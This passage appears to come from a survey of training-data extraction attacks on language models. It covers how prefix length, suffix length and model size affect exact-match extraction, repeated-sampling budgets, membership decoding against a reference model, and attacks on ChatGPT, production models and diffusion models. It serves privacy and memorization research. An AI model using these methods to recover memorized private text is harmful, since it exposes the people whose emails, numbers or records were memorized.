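Longer prefixes make extraction easier. Zhang and colleagues found that the exact-match rate rose roughly in a straight line as the prefix grew from 10 to 50 tokens. Ozdayi and colleagues describe the increase in their tests as roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the prefix adds about the same amount. They also found that a soft prompt's advantage over greedy decoding shrinks as the prefix grows.

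Part of the drop with short prefixes may be due to ambiguity. Each 50-token prefix has only one continuation in the Pile, but its last ten tokens may have many. After a short prefix, the model could output training text from another document and still fail the test.

Context beyond 50 tokens would help far more than any of the attacks did. If Al-Kaswan and colleagues' account of the selection is right, cutting the context from 100 tokens to 50 lowers greedy decoding's score by about 54 percentage points. The best attacks recover only about 20 of those points.

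Ozdayi and colleagues found that extraction success fell roughly exponentially with suffix length, as expected if every additional token carried a similar risk of error. A success rate of 45% over 50 tokens corresponds to a 98.4% chance of getting each token right. At that rate, the model would complete about 85% of 10-token suffixes and 20% of 100-token suffixes. The higher success rate on short suffixes matters for privacy because a phone number or password takes up only a few tokens. Soft prompts helped more with long suffixes, raising the success rate by 9.3 percentage points for 50 tokens and 5.3 points for five.

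Larger models reproduce more of the passages. When Yu and colleagues combined context windows with a bonus for confident tokens, the exact-match rate was 46.8% on GPT-Neo 1.3B and 54.8% on the 2.7B model. In Al-Kaswan and colleagues' tests with greedy decoding, moving to the larger model raised the rate from 45.6% to 56.3%. Doubling the model's size added slightly more than a soft prompt did. Zhang and colleagues found that extraction kept increasing from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and that ETHICIST beat the other methods they tested at every size.

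These comparisons probably understate the effect of size. The organizers chose passages that the 1.3B model had memorized, so text that only the larger models had memorized is missing from the benchmark.

### Success within a given number of attempts

An attack that fails after 100 attempts may succeed after 1,000. Hayes and colleagues therefore define extraction in terms of a number of attempts $n$ and a probability $p$. A suffix is *$(n,p)$-discoverably extractable* if $n$ independent samples have at least a probability $p$ of including it. If one sample succeeds with probability $q$, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the number required:

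$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

| Chance of success in one attempt, $q$ | Attempts for a 90% chance | Chance of success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 22 | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 230 | 63% |
| 0.001 | 2,302 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 23,025 | 1% |

The researchers can calculate the probability of generating a suffix without running all these attempts. They feed the true text through the model once, read off the probability of each suffix token under the chosen decoding method, and multiply these probabilities. To check the method, they generated 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched the calculation. Because the method requires the true suffix, a developer can use it to audit a model, but an attacker can't use it on an unknown suffix.

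In the contest, "not extracted" should therefore be read as "not extracted within this budget". ETHICIST missed the right suffix for about 31% of prefixes after 100 attempts. A suffix with a 3% chance per attempt would appear at least once in 100 attempts 95% of the time, so most of the missed suffixes probably have a lower chance than that under ETHICIST's settings, though not necessarily zero.

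In the Delft team's trial, the chance of generating the correct suffix varied widely between passages. With 1, 10 and 100 candidates per prefix, the team's main method generated the correct suffix for 28%, 58% and 69% of the prefixes. If every suffix had the same 28% chance per candidate, ten candidates would have raised the share to 96%. Some suffixes must therefore be almost certain to appear and others very rare. At the team's speed, the contest's 24-hour limit allowed about 2,400 candidates per prefix, enough to give a suffix with a 0.1% chance per candidate ($q=0.001$) a 91% chance of appearing at least once.

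More attempts can't recover suffixes that the sampling method can't generate. In Hayes and colleagues' tests on Enron emails, greedy decoding extracted 3.07% of the suffixes from Pythia 12B, and the extraction rate with sampling leveled off at 16.07% even with a very large number of attempts.

The value of extra attempts depends on whether the attacker can recognize a correct guess. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a criminal who can test credit card numbers by other means. Candidate coverage is the relevant measure for this attacker, who needs only one correct number among 100. An attacker who can't check the guesses has to rely on their ranking, and more candidates also bring more plausible wrong answers. The contest score is a better guide to how well this second attacker would do.

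### Suffixes with only a few hard tokens

Chen and Shokri's measure counts the suffix tokens that are not the model's top prediction. They applied it to 7,000 Pile passages with 10-token suffixes. With Pythia 6.9B, 10.5% of the suffixes had no such tokens, 8.2% had one and 10.6% had two. More than 40% of the suffixes from GitHub code had none.

The paper calls the remaining 89.5% of suffixes partially memorized, which is too broad. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-Neo 1.3B predicted a third of the tokens correctly in Pile passages it had never seen, so a suffix with 60–70% of its tokens wrong may involve no memorization. Suffixes with only one or two wrong tokens are more likely to be partially memorized.

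To recover these, Chen and Shokri use membership decoding, their method of comparing the target model's token probabilities with a reference model's. It considers only the target's 20 most likely tokens. With $f(v)$ for the target's probability and $h(v)$ for the reference's, the score is

$$\text{score}(v)=\frac{2f(v)}{(1+\alpha)\,h(v)+(1-\alpha)},\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

In the earlier email example, the target model gives "Monday" a probability of 0.40 and the correct "Tuesday" 0.30. If the reference model, which hasn't memorized the email, gives the two words 0.45 and 0.10, their scores are 0.68 and 0.92, so the method picks "Tuesday".

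With $\alpha=1$, the score would be the plain ratio $f(v)/h(v)$, which can be very high for absurd tokens. A token with $f(v)=0.001$ and $h(v)=0.00001$ has a ratio of 100, compared with 3 for "Tuesday". The constant in the denominator prevents such high scores. In the experiments, the plain ratio recovered almost nothing, even from suffixes that greedy decoding reproduces perfectly.

| Tokens that are not the first choice | Share of suffixes | Recovered by greedy decoding | Recovered by membership decoding |
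|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% | 100% | 87.1% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 0 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 0 | 0.2% |

These figures are for Pythia 6.9B, with the recovery rates averaged over seven kinds of text. Used alone, the new method recovers slightly fewer suffixes than greedy decoding. It loses more than one percentage point of all suffixes from the first group and gains about 0.8 points from the other two. An attacker who could submit both methods' guesses would recover about 11.3%, compared with 10.5% for greedy decoding alone. The new method works about as well on 50-token suffixes, the length used in the contest. With Pythia 2.8B, it recovered 6.0% of those with one hard token and 0.5% of those with two.

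The main obstacle is recognizing the right token. In a separate test, Chen and Shokri looked only at points where the model's first choice was wrong. The right token was among the model's 20 most likely tokens in about 80% of cases, but their score ranked it first in fewer than 10%.

### What a real attacker would have

Besides the paywalled articles mentioned earlier, a partly leaked document or a record with the personal details masked might give an attacker the exact prefix, as Chen and Shokri point out. The attack is much less useful to someone who knows only a person's name. An attacker working from memory or a poor scan would get some tokens wrong, and the papers in the results table test shorter prefixes but not inaccurate ones.

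A service that keeps its model's weights private may still return token probabilities. Chen and Shokri assume a service that returns them for the 20 most likely tokens, as they report OpenAI's chat interface does. They found that fewer suffixes can be recovered when the service returns probabilities for fewer tokens. A provider can also limit the number of requests, which makes repeated sampling less likely to succeed.

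Training pairs are hardest to obtain when a model was trained on private records, the most worrying case, because an attacker may have no examples of those records.

The contest's confidence scores would also be much less reliable on ordinary passages, because the contest passages were unusually easy and about half the guesses were right. By its 100th error, the Delft team had accepted 405 of its 498 right guesses (81%) and 100 of its 502 wrong ones (20%), so four out of five accepted guesses were correct. If an attacker tried 1,000 ordinary passages and guessed only ten suffixes correctly, the same acceptance rates would let through about eight right guesses and 197 wrong ones, so only 4% of the accepted guesses would be correct.

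The real result might be better than this, because wrong guesses about ordinary text may have a higher loss and be easier to reject. An attacker could also set a stricter threshold. But 80% precision on the contest passages may not hold for other text.

### Extraction at scale and from newer models

Untargeted attacks extracted far more data than the early GPT-2 results had suggested they would. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* reports extracting gigabytes of training data from open models, including GPT-Neo, without prior knowledge of the dataset. The 1,000 suffixes in a contest round total only about 200 kilobytes. Seven of the eight contest organizers co-wrote the paper. In 2022, some of them had expected that extracting most memorized data would take qualitatively new attacks, but the paper found that existing techniques were enough for models without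 safety training. ChatGPT required a new attack, which made it emit training data 150 times as often as in normal use.

This doesn't mean that targeted extraction is easy, because a model can leak gigabytes of text and still fail to complete a specific email.

The contest's format of a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix is still standard in research and in developers' reports, according to *Extracting books from production language models*. The paper also shows that commercial systems can memorize passages far longer than 50 tokens. In tests from August and September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, although most of the paper's experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book.

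*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tests models that can fill in missing tokens anywhere in a passage, so an attacker can also use text that comes after the secret. With the same number of known tokens, a fine-tuned version of LLaDA-8B exactly reproduced 0.18% of Pile passages when the known text was all at the start and 0.41% when it was split between the two ends.

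When the known tokens were scattered at random, the model filled in 56% of the missing ones correctly but completed only 0.37% of the passages without an error. The paper attributes the high token accuracy mostly to the surrounding known tokens. Five-beam search on the contest passages got about 69% of the suffix tokens right and reproduced 51% of the suffixes exactly. Two attacks with fairly similar token accuracy can therefore differ more than a hundredfold in how many complete passages they recover.
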